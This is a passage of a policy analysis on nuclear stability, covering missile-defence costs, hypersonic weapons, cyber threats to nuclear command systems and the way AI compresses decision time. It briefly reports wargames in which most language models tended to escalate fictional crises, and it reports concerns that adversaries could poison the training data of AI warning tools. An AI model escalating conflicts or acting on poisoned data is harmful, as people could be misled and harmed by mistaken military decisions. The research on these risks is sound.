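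CBO put the cost of a system that would carry out Trump's order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 per cent of that. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains why they cost so much. An interceptor in low orbit is out of reach of a given launch site most of the time. To keep 20 within range, enough to fire two at each of 10 missiles, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit and would have to replace each one about every five years. At the same ratio, engaging missiles from all of China's 320 or so new silos at once would take about 250,000 interceptors.

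Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion and says CBO "did not estimate the architecture that we're building", according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (2026). CBO's head of national security analysis says the Pentagon has refused to brief CBO on that architecture. Guetlein's figure also covers ten years, a different period from CBO's.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.5 billion, nearly all of it through a special bill outside the regular defence budget. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that in November Senate appropriators objected to that method, proposed adding $9.4 billion through regular accounts and asked for an independent cost estimate.

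CBO concluded that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system. China still has reason to worry, because CBO also found that the system could engage every missile in a small attack by either country, and Chinese retaliation after an American first strike would be small. The 22 launchers that might survive in the CSIS estimate are more than twice as many as the interceptors in orbit could engage at once. But crews who had just come under nuclear attack might not manage to fire together, and ground-based interceptors could try to intercept any missiles that got past those in orbit. Russia has less to fear, because far more of its warheads would probably survive.

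### How China and Russia have responded

In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia accused the United States of using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome*. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* finds that analysts in both countries consider it a more aggressive break with past American policy but doubt that it will work, and that the Russian analysts are optimistic about defeating it.

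Much of the Russian and Chinese arms build-up came before Golden Dome, so Golden Dome can't have caused it, although earlier American defences may have contributed. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to defeat American defences, including the Avangard glider. China's build-up of silos and warheads was also well under way when Golden Dome was announced in 2025.

CSIS expects both countries to look for ways around the system rather than copy it. SpaceWar mentions anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic missiles and attacks large enough to exhaust the interceptors. It also cites a Chinese newspaper report that a research institute in Nanjing is leading work on a "Chinese version of the Golden Dome", based on a system for pooling early-warning data.

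Anti-satellite weapons would create another reason to act early. A government that thought it might need its nuclear missiles might want to destroy some of the orbiting interceptors while the war was still conventional. American officers might see this as preparation for a nuclear launch, especially if the attack also damaged the satellites that track missiles.

### The case for limited defences

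Supporters of Golden Dome are mostly worried about small attacks. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* justifies it partly by the danger that a rival might fire, or threaten to fire, a few nuclear missiles to make the United States back down. Without a defence, one missile is enough to carry out such a threat. If a defence stops 80 per cent of missiles, the rival would have to fire about five to expect one hit, and would risk a much larger retaliation. The drawback, according to CBO's analysis as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, is that a rival that did decide to attack would have reason to attack on a large scale.

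A defence could also give leaders more time. If satellites reported one or two incoming missiles, a president who trusted the interceptors could wait before deciding whether to retaliate. Protecting command posts would help too, because the fear of losing them is one of the main reasons to decide quickly. But the defence would have to be very reliable. If five missiles were aimed at a command post and the defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would have only about a one in three chance of stopping them all. At 95 per cent, the chance would be about three in four. Against an attack by hundreds of missiles, the president would still have to decide before the silos were hit.

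The effect of a missile defence therefore depends on what it protects. Interceptors that guard silos and command posts make retaliation more certain and reduce the pressure to fire early, while those that guard cities reduce the damage from the other side's retaliation, which is Beijing's concern. A system that covers the whole country, as Trump's order requires, has both effects.

Marc Berkowitz, a Pentagon official, rejects the idea that stability should depend on leaving American society open to retaliation. According to The Washington Times (2026), he argues that Russia and China build missile defences themselves and oppose American ones because these would weaken their threats. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* adds that it is hard to imagine either country launching a massive nuclear strike because the United States had decided to build Golden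 Dome. That is true, but the usual worry is about a later crisis in which Russia or China already expects an attack.

A better reply to the 100-missile example is that no attacker could know the numbers in advance. If the defence stopped only 40 per cent, six warheads would land instead of two. By Wu's standard, this doubt may be enough to deter an American attack. But the same uncertainty can still alarm China, whose planners have to guard against the defence working better than the Americans expect.

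### Do hypersonic weapons restore mutual vulnerability?

Putin presents Avangard as a response to American weapons, and Ding and Jiang present the DF-17 the same way. Such gliders could be stabilising if they guarantee retaliation. Whether Russia and China need them to guarantee retaliation depends on where in a missile's flight a defence tries to stop it.

| Where the defence acts | Ballistic missile with decoys | Glider |
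|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | Exposed, because it has not released its decoys | Equally exposed, because it uses the same kind of rocket |
| Mid-flight, in space | Decoys hide the warhead | Flies too low for interceptors that work only in space |
| Final approach | The air strips away light decoys, but the warhead is very fast | Can turn, but has lost much of its speed |

The current American defence against intercontinental missiles intercepts them in mid-flight and is meant only for small attacks by countries such as North Korea. A glider would avoid it, and American officials say they need entirely new interceptors and sensors to stop gliders, according to Defense Daily's *GAO Warns MDA Faces Big Technical Challenges For Hypersonic Defense*. But decoys already cause mid-flight defences serious trouble. A 2026 physics talk, *The "Golden Dome": Space-Based Interceptors and Their Implications*,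 gives this as one of the main reasons for trying to hit missiles during the boost phase instead. CBO also expects that Russia or China could overwhelm even its much larger hypothetical system with the missiles they have today.

Gliders would not help much against working boost-phase interceptors either, since those would attack the rocket before the glider separated. Faster-burning rockets, more missiles fired at once or attacks on the satellites would work better. Near the target, a long-range glider may fly at less than half the speed of a ballistic warhead. That could make it easier to hit, although it can still dodge.

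Russia and China therefore don't need gliders to get past current defences. Gliders make more sense as insurance in case defences improve. If AI eventually allows sensors to pick out warheads among decoys, a weapon that flies below the mid-flight interceptors would become much more useful. Even then, it could be used to retaliate only if its launcher survived the first strike. A glider in a silo is as easy to destroy as any other missile there, so its owner would face the same pressure to launch it early.

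## What happens when cyber or electronic attack reaches warning and command systems?

To launch its missiles before an attack destroys them, a government must detect the attack in time and get its orders to the crews. Both depend on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. An enemy who disrupted that system could reduce the time a leader has to decide without attacking the missiles themselves.

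Satellites and radars collect evidence of an attack, and processing centres combine it. Command posts on the ground and in aircraft issue orders. Radio, satellite and cable links carry messages between them.

An enemy could interfere through electronic warfare, which uses radio signals to block or deceive equipment, through computer networks, or by attacking satellites directly.

| Interference | Effect | What the operators notice |
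|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns a radio or satellite signal in noise | The link fails at once |
| Spoofing | Sends a false signal that looks genuine | Perhaps nothing, until another source contradicts it |
| Blinding | Dazzles or damages a satellite's sensor | A sudden loss of data, which may look like a fault |
| Network intrusion | Lets an outsider copy, alter or block data | Perhaps nothing for months |

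Blair's timeline shows how much time the United States could lose if its warning satellites were blinded. With the satellites working, it gets 26 minutes of warning, and everything except the president's deliberation takes 19 of them. Without the satellites, ground radars would give the first warning at about minute 10, only 17 minutes before the first explosions, so the silo missiles could not get away in time even if the president decided instantly.

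An attacker who disabled the radars instead would leave the president the same amount of time but weaker evidence. According to Russia Matters, Russia's warning system, like the American one, checks satellite reports against radar. If the satellites reported a launch and the radars showed nothing, officers would have to work out whether the report was false or someone had disabled the radars. China may be weakening this safeguard. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the Chinese military's emphasis on reacting faster and merging data from many sensors compromises the requirement for two independent confirmations.

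### Which parts of the network matter most

Blinding a whole warning system would be much harder than blinding one satellite. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger depends on the network's structure. A network with many small parts and several routes between them gets worse gradually as parts fail, while one with a few large hubs is faster and easier to control but may collapse after losing one or two of them.

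Suppose a president can send an order by four separate routes, and an attacker has a 70 per cent chance of cutting each one. The chance of cutting all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 per cent. If all four pass through the same switching centre, which the attacker has a 70 per cent chance of disabling, the extra routes provide no protection against that attack.

Modern sensor networks now resemble the first design more closely. Missile warning once relied on a few satellites, but sensors are now numerous and varied, so an attacker would need a different way into each kind. AI can also help keep the overall picture usable when some sensors fail. But the sensors all send their data to a small number of processing centres, which are more valuable targets. Command posts are also scarce, partly because governments don't want many people to be able to order a nuclear launch. Schneider considers command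 posts the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose.

The links also vary in how secure they are. Cables are the most secure because an attacker needs physical access to them. Signals of satellite ground stations are easier to jam than those of a moving aircraft because the stations stay in one place.

Schneider also considers whether nuclear and conventional forces share the network, and predicts a different danger from each combination.

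| | A few large hubs | Many small parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| **Nuclear forces only** | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker is most likely to strike warning and command systems deliberately when it knows exactly what it is hitting and expects the damage to last. When these systems are shared and complex, the effects of an attack are less certain, which discourages a planned first strike but makes mistakes more likely. These predictions come from network theory, and the details needed to test them are secret.

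The effects of even a successful attack on command systems would probably be temporary. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, calls a permanent "kill switch" fanciful, because a state with enough time could find other ways to send its orders, including some that use no electronics. Acton thinks a cyberattack could at best act as a "pause button", and would probably not affect every system equally. A pause would still help an attacker already hunting mobile launchers by giving it more time to complete the attack cycle.

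Schneider worries most about attacks on data. Operators who discover one false report may stop trusting everything else on their screens, especially if they don't understand how the software produced it. An attacker could cause this distrust without disabling anything. One reassuring sign, Schneider notes, is that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

### An attack meant for the conventional war

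James Acton's entanglement argument concerns an attacker that, unlike those discussed so far, does not intend to weaken its enemy's nuclear forces.

1. Some satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces.
2. In a conventional war, an enemy has good military reasons to attack them.
3. The attack weakens the victim's nuclear warning or command, whatever the attacker intended.
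4. The victim can't see the attacker's intentions, and a nuclear attack might begin in the same way.
5. The victim therefore prepares for nuclear war, makes nuclear threats or even uses a nuclear weapon.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States, China and Russia all have at least some warning or command equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional operations. *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*, in The National Interest, quotes Acton's explanation that the United States used its early-warning satellites only to detect nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s. The satellites now also alert defences against conventional missiles, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

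Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan with conventional weapons, and China fires DF-26 missiles at the American base on Guam. US satellites detect the launches and alert the interceptors that protect the base. China jams the satellites' links to the ground so that more missiles get through. The jamming has a conventional purpose, but it also leaves American officers less able to detect a nuclear launch. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear warhead, so the officers might conclude that China is weakening their defences before a nuclear strike.

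Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It can happen if Washington misjudges what China will do next, even if it does not fear losing its whole nuclear force. American policy adds to the danger, because the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems.

The same mistake could happen in the other direction. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, expects American conventional gliders to give Chinese warning satellites a new role in conventional war, since satellites are probably the best way to detect the gliders' launch. American commanders would then have a reason to attack those satellites. If China had moved to launch on warning, it might fear losing its silo missiles unless it launched them first. The conventional attack would both reduce China's warning and make its missiles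 more vulnerable.

The fourth and fifth steps are less certain. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* notes that states have attacked systems with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. Ukraine's strikes on Russian early-warning radars are a recent example. The paper also suggests there may be "deterrence through entanglement" if leaders decide that attacking such systems is too risky.

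That restraint requires leaders to know which systems their enemy shares, and China and Russia reveal less about this than the United States. It also requires someone to consider the risk before the war. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that military plans to attack enemy communications do not account for the escalation that might follow. Past strikes are reassuring about single attacks, but none took place in a war between two large nuclear powers attacking each other's satellites and networks at the same time.

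### Spies, saboteurs and the wrong suspect

A missile strike on a radar station is clearly an attack, but a defender who finds an intruder in a computer network may not know whether the intruder is spying or preparing sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of how this uncertainty might affect a crisis between the United States and China, explains that serious cyberattacks usually require long reconnaissance inside the target network, which looks to the defender much like ordinary espionage. The intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 started out as spies.

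Defenders search their networks harder when they expect trouble, so they are more likely to find intruders during a crisis. An intrusion that began a year earlier may then look like part of a new attack.

Acton adds that even proof of espionage might not calm the victim, because the stolen data might include the locations of mobile launchers and the breach would show that at least some of the victim's defences had failed. Malicious software can also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one.

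A false alarm about a cyberattack has no clear end point, unlike one about missiles, which ends when no missiles arrive. A well-hidden cyberattack might leave no sign until someone tried to launch a weapon and failed, so officers who believe their enemy is very skilled may mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

Suppose an ordinary fault stops a warning satellite from sending data on one day in 100, and an attack would certainly silence it. On a quiet day, officers might put the chance of an attack at one in 10,000. If the satellite then went silent, the probability that an attack was the cause would be about 1 per cent. In a crisis, they might put the chance of an attack that day at one in 20, and the probability after the same silence would be about 84 per cent.

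Finding out who is responsible takes longer still. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, American officials discovered that someone had broken into military networks. According to Acton, they assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. In a crisis with China, officials might similarly blame Beijing for a Russian or North Korean intrusion.

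Cyber operations can therefore add to the time pressure on decision-makers. They can disrupt a system in seconds, while finding out what happened and who did it may take days or weeks. No such investigation could finish within the half hour that a missile takes to arrive.

A government that discovers an intrusion in its warning or command systems comes under severe pressure to decide quickly if it also detects what may be incoming missiles, or fears that it will soon be unable to send orders. The intrusion alone does not force it to decide within half an hour.

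*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* reports that studies of past cases, surveys and simulations have found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. It still concludes that the risk can't be dismissed, because the United States and China have not had a military crisis since both developed cyberattack capabilities in the mid-2000s. Chinese writers recognise that a cyberattack is hard to distinguish from preparation for one, but do not discuss how that might lead to escalation.

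### What players did when their command system was vulnerable

Many theorists expected that a state with a vulnerable command system would be tempted to strike first, before it lost control of its weapons. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested this in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran it 12 times, at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries, and once online.

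Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong rival stirred up a revolt in a border region and took control of it. In the second, the rival invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the rival had the same weapon. Some teams were in both conditions, and some were in neither.

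| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, not vulnerable | 41% | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon, also vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable, no cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, the teams that were only vulnerable used none and were the least likely to put their forces on alert. Many players on those teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained, sometimes because they doubted that their own nuclear weapons would work.

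Having the cyber weapon made teams bolder. Among teams that had it in the second scenario, 82 per cent of those that were not vulnerable used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were. Many combined it with plans for air strikes or other attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had not received such a weapon included one in their plans anyway.

These results resemble Schelling's model of calm players. Fear of the other side did not cause a spiral, but a greater expected gain from attacking led some teams to attack. Schneider and her colleagues attribute much of this to overconfidence, because the instructions described the weapon and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms.

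Vulnerability was also dangerous because it led some teams to pre-delegate launch authority or let machines launch automatically. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3. Under that order, a computer failure mistaken for an attack could have started a nuclear war.

The percentages for nuclear use are based on a small number of teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 per cent was roughly six teams. The organisers also made the cyber weapon much more powerful than most experts expect a real one to be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves.

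The game also did not test the dangers of confusion or haste. The organisers told teams whether they were vulnerable, so nobody had to interpret a silent satellite or a strange file, and teams had about three hours for the two scenarios. The results are therefore good evidence against the claim that vulnerability alone makes people strike first, but they provide little evidence of how a president would act with a few minutes and contradictory data.

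### How far AI has changed the threat

Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, predicted that AI would make cyberattacks faster, larger and harder to trace, and would let less skilled attackers carry them out. At the time they called AI's effect on nuclear security largely theoretical.

AI hacking has since become real. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. In December, *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that attackers had used AI in recent break-ins into American and Canadian systems.

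None of this shows whether AI could get into an isolated nuclear network. An AI model can examine public software repeatedly, but an attacker may have no copy of the software that runs a missile command centre, so finding a flaw in it may be much harder. Governments that know more have good reason to keep that knowledge secret.

Isolating a command system does not fully protect it either. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, and these could connect nuclear networks to conventional ones. Russian experts disagree about the danger. Three, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that Russia's isolated command system was probably not vulnerable to cyberattack. Another wrote that cyber weapons were probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats.

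AI also helps defenders. It can search their software for flaws before an enemy does, and Konkel and DiMolfetta report that NATO's members already use it this way. It can detect unusual activity on a network, and Johnson and Krabill suggest it could match malicious software to earlier attacks to help identify the attacker. That would reduce the delay in understanding what had happened. In electronic warfare, AI could help a jammer recognise an unfamiliar signal sooner, but it could also help a radio find a clear frequency.

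Defenders of nuclear networks can access their own software and have years to test it. They lose some of that advantage if they have to check every repair slowly before installing it on a system that must not fail. AI tools may also give an attacker something new to deceive. According to China Brief, some Chinese experts warn that an enemy could corrupt the data these tools learn from and lead them to the wrong conclusion about an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said in September 2026 that states were already bringing AI into nuclear systems without the safety and security frameworks needed to manage the consequences.

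## Where does AI shorten the time people have to decide?

Before firing a weapon, an armed force has to notice a threat, work out what is happening, choose targets and compare plans. AI can speed up all of these steps, which should give people more time to decide. If software assesses a radar signal in one minute instead of three, officers have two extra minutes to think. But they lose that time if their commanders use it to act sooner, or if an enemy with similar software acts sooner.

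| Stage | What AI does | How it gives people time | How it takes time from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Separates missiles from false tracks | The assessment ends sooner | Governments may cut the staff who check it |
| Intelligence summaries | Condenses thousands of reports | Analysts save hours of reading | A polished error spreads before anyone checks it |
| Target lists | Finds and ranks targets | Analysts can spend longer on each one | There may be more targets than people can check |
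| Courses of action | Drafts plans | Staff save days of writing | The enemy has less time to respond |
| Execution | Guides or fires weapons | People can set the rules in advance | Nobody has time to step in |

The case for AI is strongest in missile warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by analysing an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor. In Blair's timeline of a nuclear alert, early-warning teams take three minutes to report how confident they are. If software cut that to one minute and every later step started two minutes earlier, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven, though radar confirmation would come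 no sooner.

Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also expects faster detection to leave more time for careful thought. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, warns that engineers would have to train detection software on simulations, because there are no recordings of real nuclear attacks. A government that trusted the software completely might remove the officers who could doubt its warnings, as a Soviet officer doubted a false alarm in 1983. Agahi adds that software good at detecting launches may not account for the political situation well enough to assess whether a launch is a threat.

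AI can give much earlier warning by finding patterns in intelligence. The contractor Rhombus Power, which used AI to summarise evidence for US agencies in 2019, later predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty, according to Fortune (2024). No radar could give nearly that much warning. But one correct prediction does not show how often the system would give false alarms.

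Breaking Defense's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) reported advice from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, that AI should write battle plans but not execute them. The group's analysts wanted at least one well-trained person to check each plan. If AI cut drafting from two days to ten minutes, adding a four-hour check would still save most of that time. But a commander in a hurry may come to see the check as the next delay to remove.

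At the execution stage, people may have no time at all, as with interceptors that must hit a missile during its boost phase.

### Why one side's speed puts pressure on the other

Suppose two armed forces each take ten hours to find, check and attack a target, including six hours of checking. If one side drops the checks, it can act ten times in 40 hours while the other acts four times. The slower side must either accept this disadvantage or drop its own checks.

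The table gives illustrative scores for each combination. Higher is better, and side A's score comes first.

| | B keeps its checks | B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its checks** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops its checks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A scores one point more by dropping its checks, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop their checks and score 2 each, instead of the 3 they would have scored by keeping them. Neither is faster than the other as a result, and both make more mistakes.

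In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, used the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which people make almost none of the decisions between observing an enemy and attacking. Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army command college, wrote of a battlefield "singularity", when people can no longer think fast enough to keep up with combat between machines. The estimate by two Chinese researchers that American nuclear decisions could take "90 seconds or less" reflects the same expectation that machines will speed up war.

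The American defence analyst Paul Scharre calls the worst outcome a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that an automated order to sell a huge number of futures contracts had helped set off the crash. High-speed trading programs then passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall. Scharre fears that rival weapons could react to each other in the same way, without any equivalent of the exchange to pause the fighting.

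In some ways war would be worse than the comparison with automated trading suggests. Exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades, but no one can reverse the sinking of a ship. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners learn how they affect each other, while rival military systems might interact for the first time in a war.

A trading program can act thousands of times a second, but even a fast glider needs five minutes to cover 750 km, and missile batteries run out of missiles. These limits would give commanders some chance to stop a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. The comparison with automated trading fits cyber and electronic warfare best, because attacks there can take effect almost at once. A flash war could also start a crisis without starting a nuclear war, as long as people still had to order a nuclear launch.

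RAND tested some of these ideas in a wargame set in East Asia, described in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, which meant giving up some of their own control as the crisis grew worse. The report concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that an enemy wanted to de-escalate. This was a single exploratory game about a conventional conflict, so it shows how machine speed could cause escalation but not how likely that is.

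Jacquelyn Schneider's wargame on vulnerable command systems used human players, but in later games AI made the decisions. In 2024 she gave five language models fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan, according to Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025). Most of the models tended to escalate. But the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, and their choices are weak evidence of how people would behave with AI advice and a deadline.

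### Would the race reach nuclear forces?

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to accept a faster but less reliable system depends mainly on how confident it is in its second strike. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little from such a system, but one that fears losing its weapons or its leaders within minutes may accept the risk.

If both sides could retaliate however fast the other was, the faster side would gain much less and the slower side would lose much less. Their scores in the table might then be 2.5 each, instead of 4 for the faster side and 1 for the slower. Each side would then score half a point more by keeping its checks, whatever the other did.

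Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, also fits the argument, because Russia may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war to make up for weaker conventional forces. Autocratic rulers have another motive to automate, because machines would make them less dependent on soldiers who might disobey.

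AI may itself change how confident states are that their weapons would survive an attack. If better surveillance made China lose confidence in its mobile launchers, Beijing might accept riskier automation. Horowitz accepts that this loss of confidence could be destabilising, but doubts that AI-driven surveillance will make launchers and submarines easy to destroy.

American behaviour fits the theory so far. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a June reassessment of their 2024 article, Scharre and Depp (2026) found that using AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon was still working to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack, but its priorities for AI were planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had recently used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. This is weak evidence for the theory, however, because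 a secure country's caution does not show what an insecure one would do.

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that AI will unavoidably spread into nuclear forces and strategy. The same methods of combining data from phones, cameras and satellites can track aircraft carriers, leaders and missiles. A tool that a country buys for conventional war could therefore alarm a nuclear rival, even if that country keeps AI out of its own launch decisions.

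Fast conventional war could also affect nuclear decisions indirectly. According to Horowitz, a government that fears losing too quickly to make a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons might adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation beforehand. Horowitz also gives the counter-argument that nuclear war plans already allow for sudden conventional defeat. A state that can still retaliate after losing a battle has less reason to hurry, unless the battle has also damaged a command system that its conventional and nuclear forces share.

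### Automating a nuclear threat

A government might also deliberately give up its time to decide. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. It becomes more believable if a machine will carry it out and the leader can no longer back down.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it.

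The result shows why automation might appeal even to a state with a secure second strike. Such a state would be using automation to frighten its opponent rather than to protect its own forces, so Horowitz's other argument does not explain the appeal. But a real government would first have to convince NATO that the system worked and that nobody could switch it off. NATO would have good reason to suspect a secret off switch, because the government's leaders would have good reason to keep one. Horowitz argues elsewhere that leaders dislike limiting their own options. Answers to a survey about an invented crisis are a limited guide to how a cabinet would weigh these doubts.

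The Soviet Union built a partly automated defensive system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Such a system might give leaders more time, because they would not have to order retaliation before the warheads landed. By contrast, a machine set to fire when NATO troops entered Estonia would leave no time to reconsider once the troops had crossed the border.

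### Trusting machines too much, then too little

The checks in the earlier example help only if people make them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it had not pointed out and followed its wrong advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

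Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to go through three periods. At first people expect too much of it, and this is when automation bias is most dangerous. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot air defence system's identification of aircraft contributed to attacks on friendly forces. Then failures and disappointment can make people trust the technology too little, even as it improves. Horowitz compares this to Union generals in the American Civil War, who were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked. Finally, with experience, people's trust comes to match what the technology can do.

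In a nuclear alert, an officer who trusts warning software too much may pass on a false alarm, while one who trusts it too little may ignore its correct finding that an alarm is false. A little too much doubt may still be safer. Horowitz thinks it could protect against automation bias in missile warning.

Training should help. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew a little about AI were especially prone to trust it too much. But AI changes quickly, so officers who have learned when to doubt one system may have to start again when its replacement arrives a year later. An armed force that keeps upgrading may therefore never reach the third period.

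### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and shows possible targets as dots on a map. Operators can click a dot to get its coordinates. Every American combatant command has Maven, according to an author interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment.

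A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each check could have taken longer, since many people can work at once and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war. If a careful check takes one analyst two hours, 1,000 checks in a day would require about 170 analysts on 12-hour shifts. With 17 analysts, each target would get about 12 minutes of an analyst's time.

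That day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Agahi says at least 123 of the dead were children. The mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime by the United States.

The cause of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted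 Minab Strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not published its findings by late November. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that does not rule out automation bias, because a person can approve a machine's recommendation without examining it properly.

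A school doesn't move, so the military didn't need to strike it within minutes of finding it. If the press accounts are right, the time pressure came from the number of targets the military wanted to hit and a shortage of people to check them. A newer satellite image might have prevented the strike, whether or not AI had helped choose the target. By the official American account, outdated maps also led US forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven. AI can cause more such errors by increasing the number of attacks. If 2 per cent of 100 targets are wrong, there are two mistaken strikes, but if AI halves the error rate and helps the military attack 1,000 targets, there are ten.

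US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. AI could help by flagging old images or signs of civilian use. But a second program using the same outdated records would probably make the same mistake as the first.

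### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an American intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

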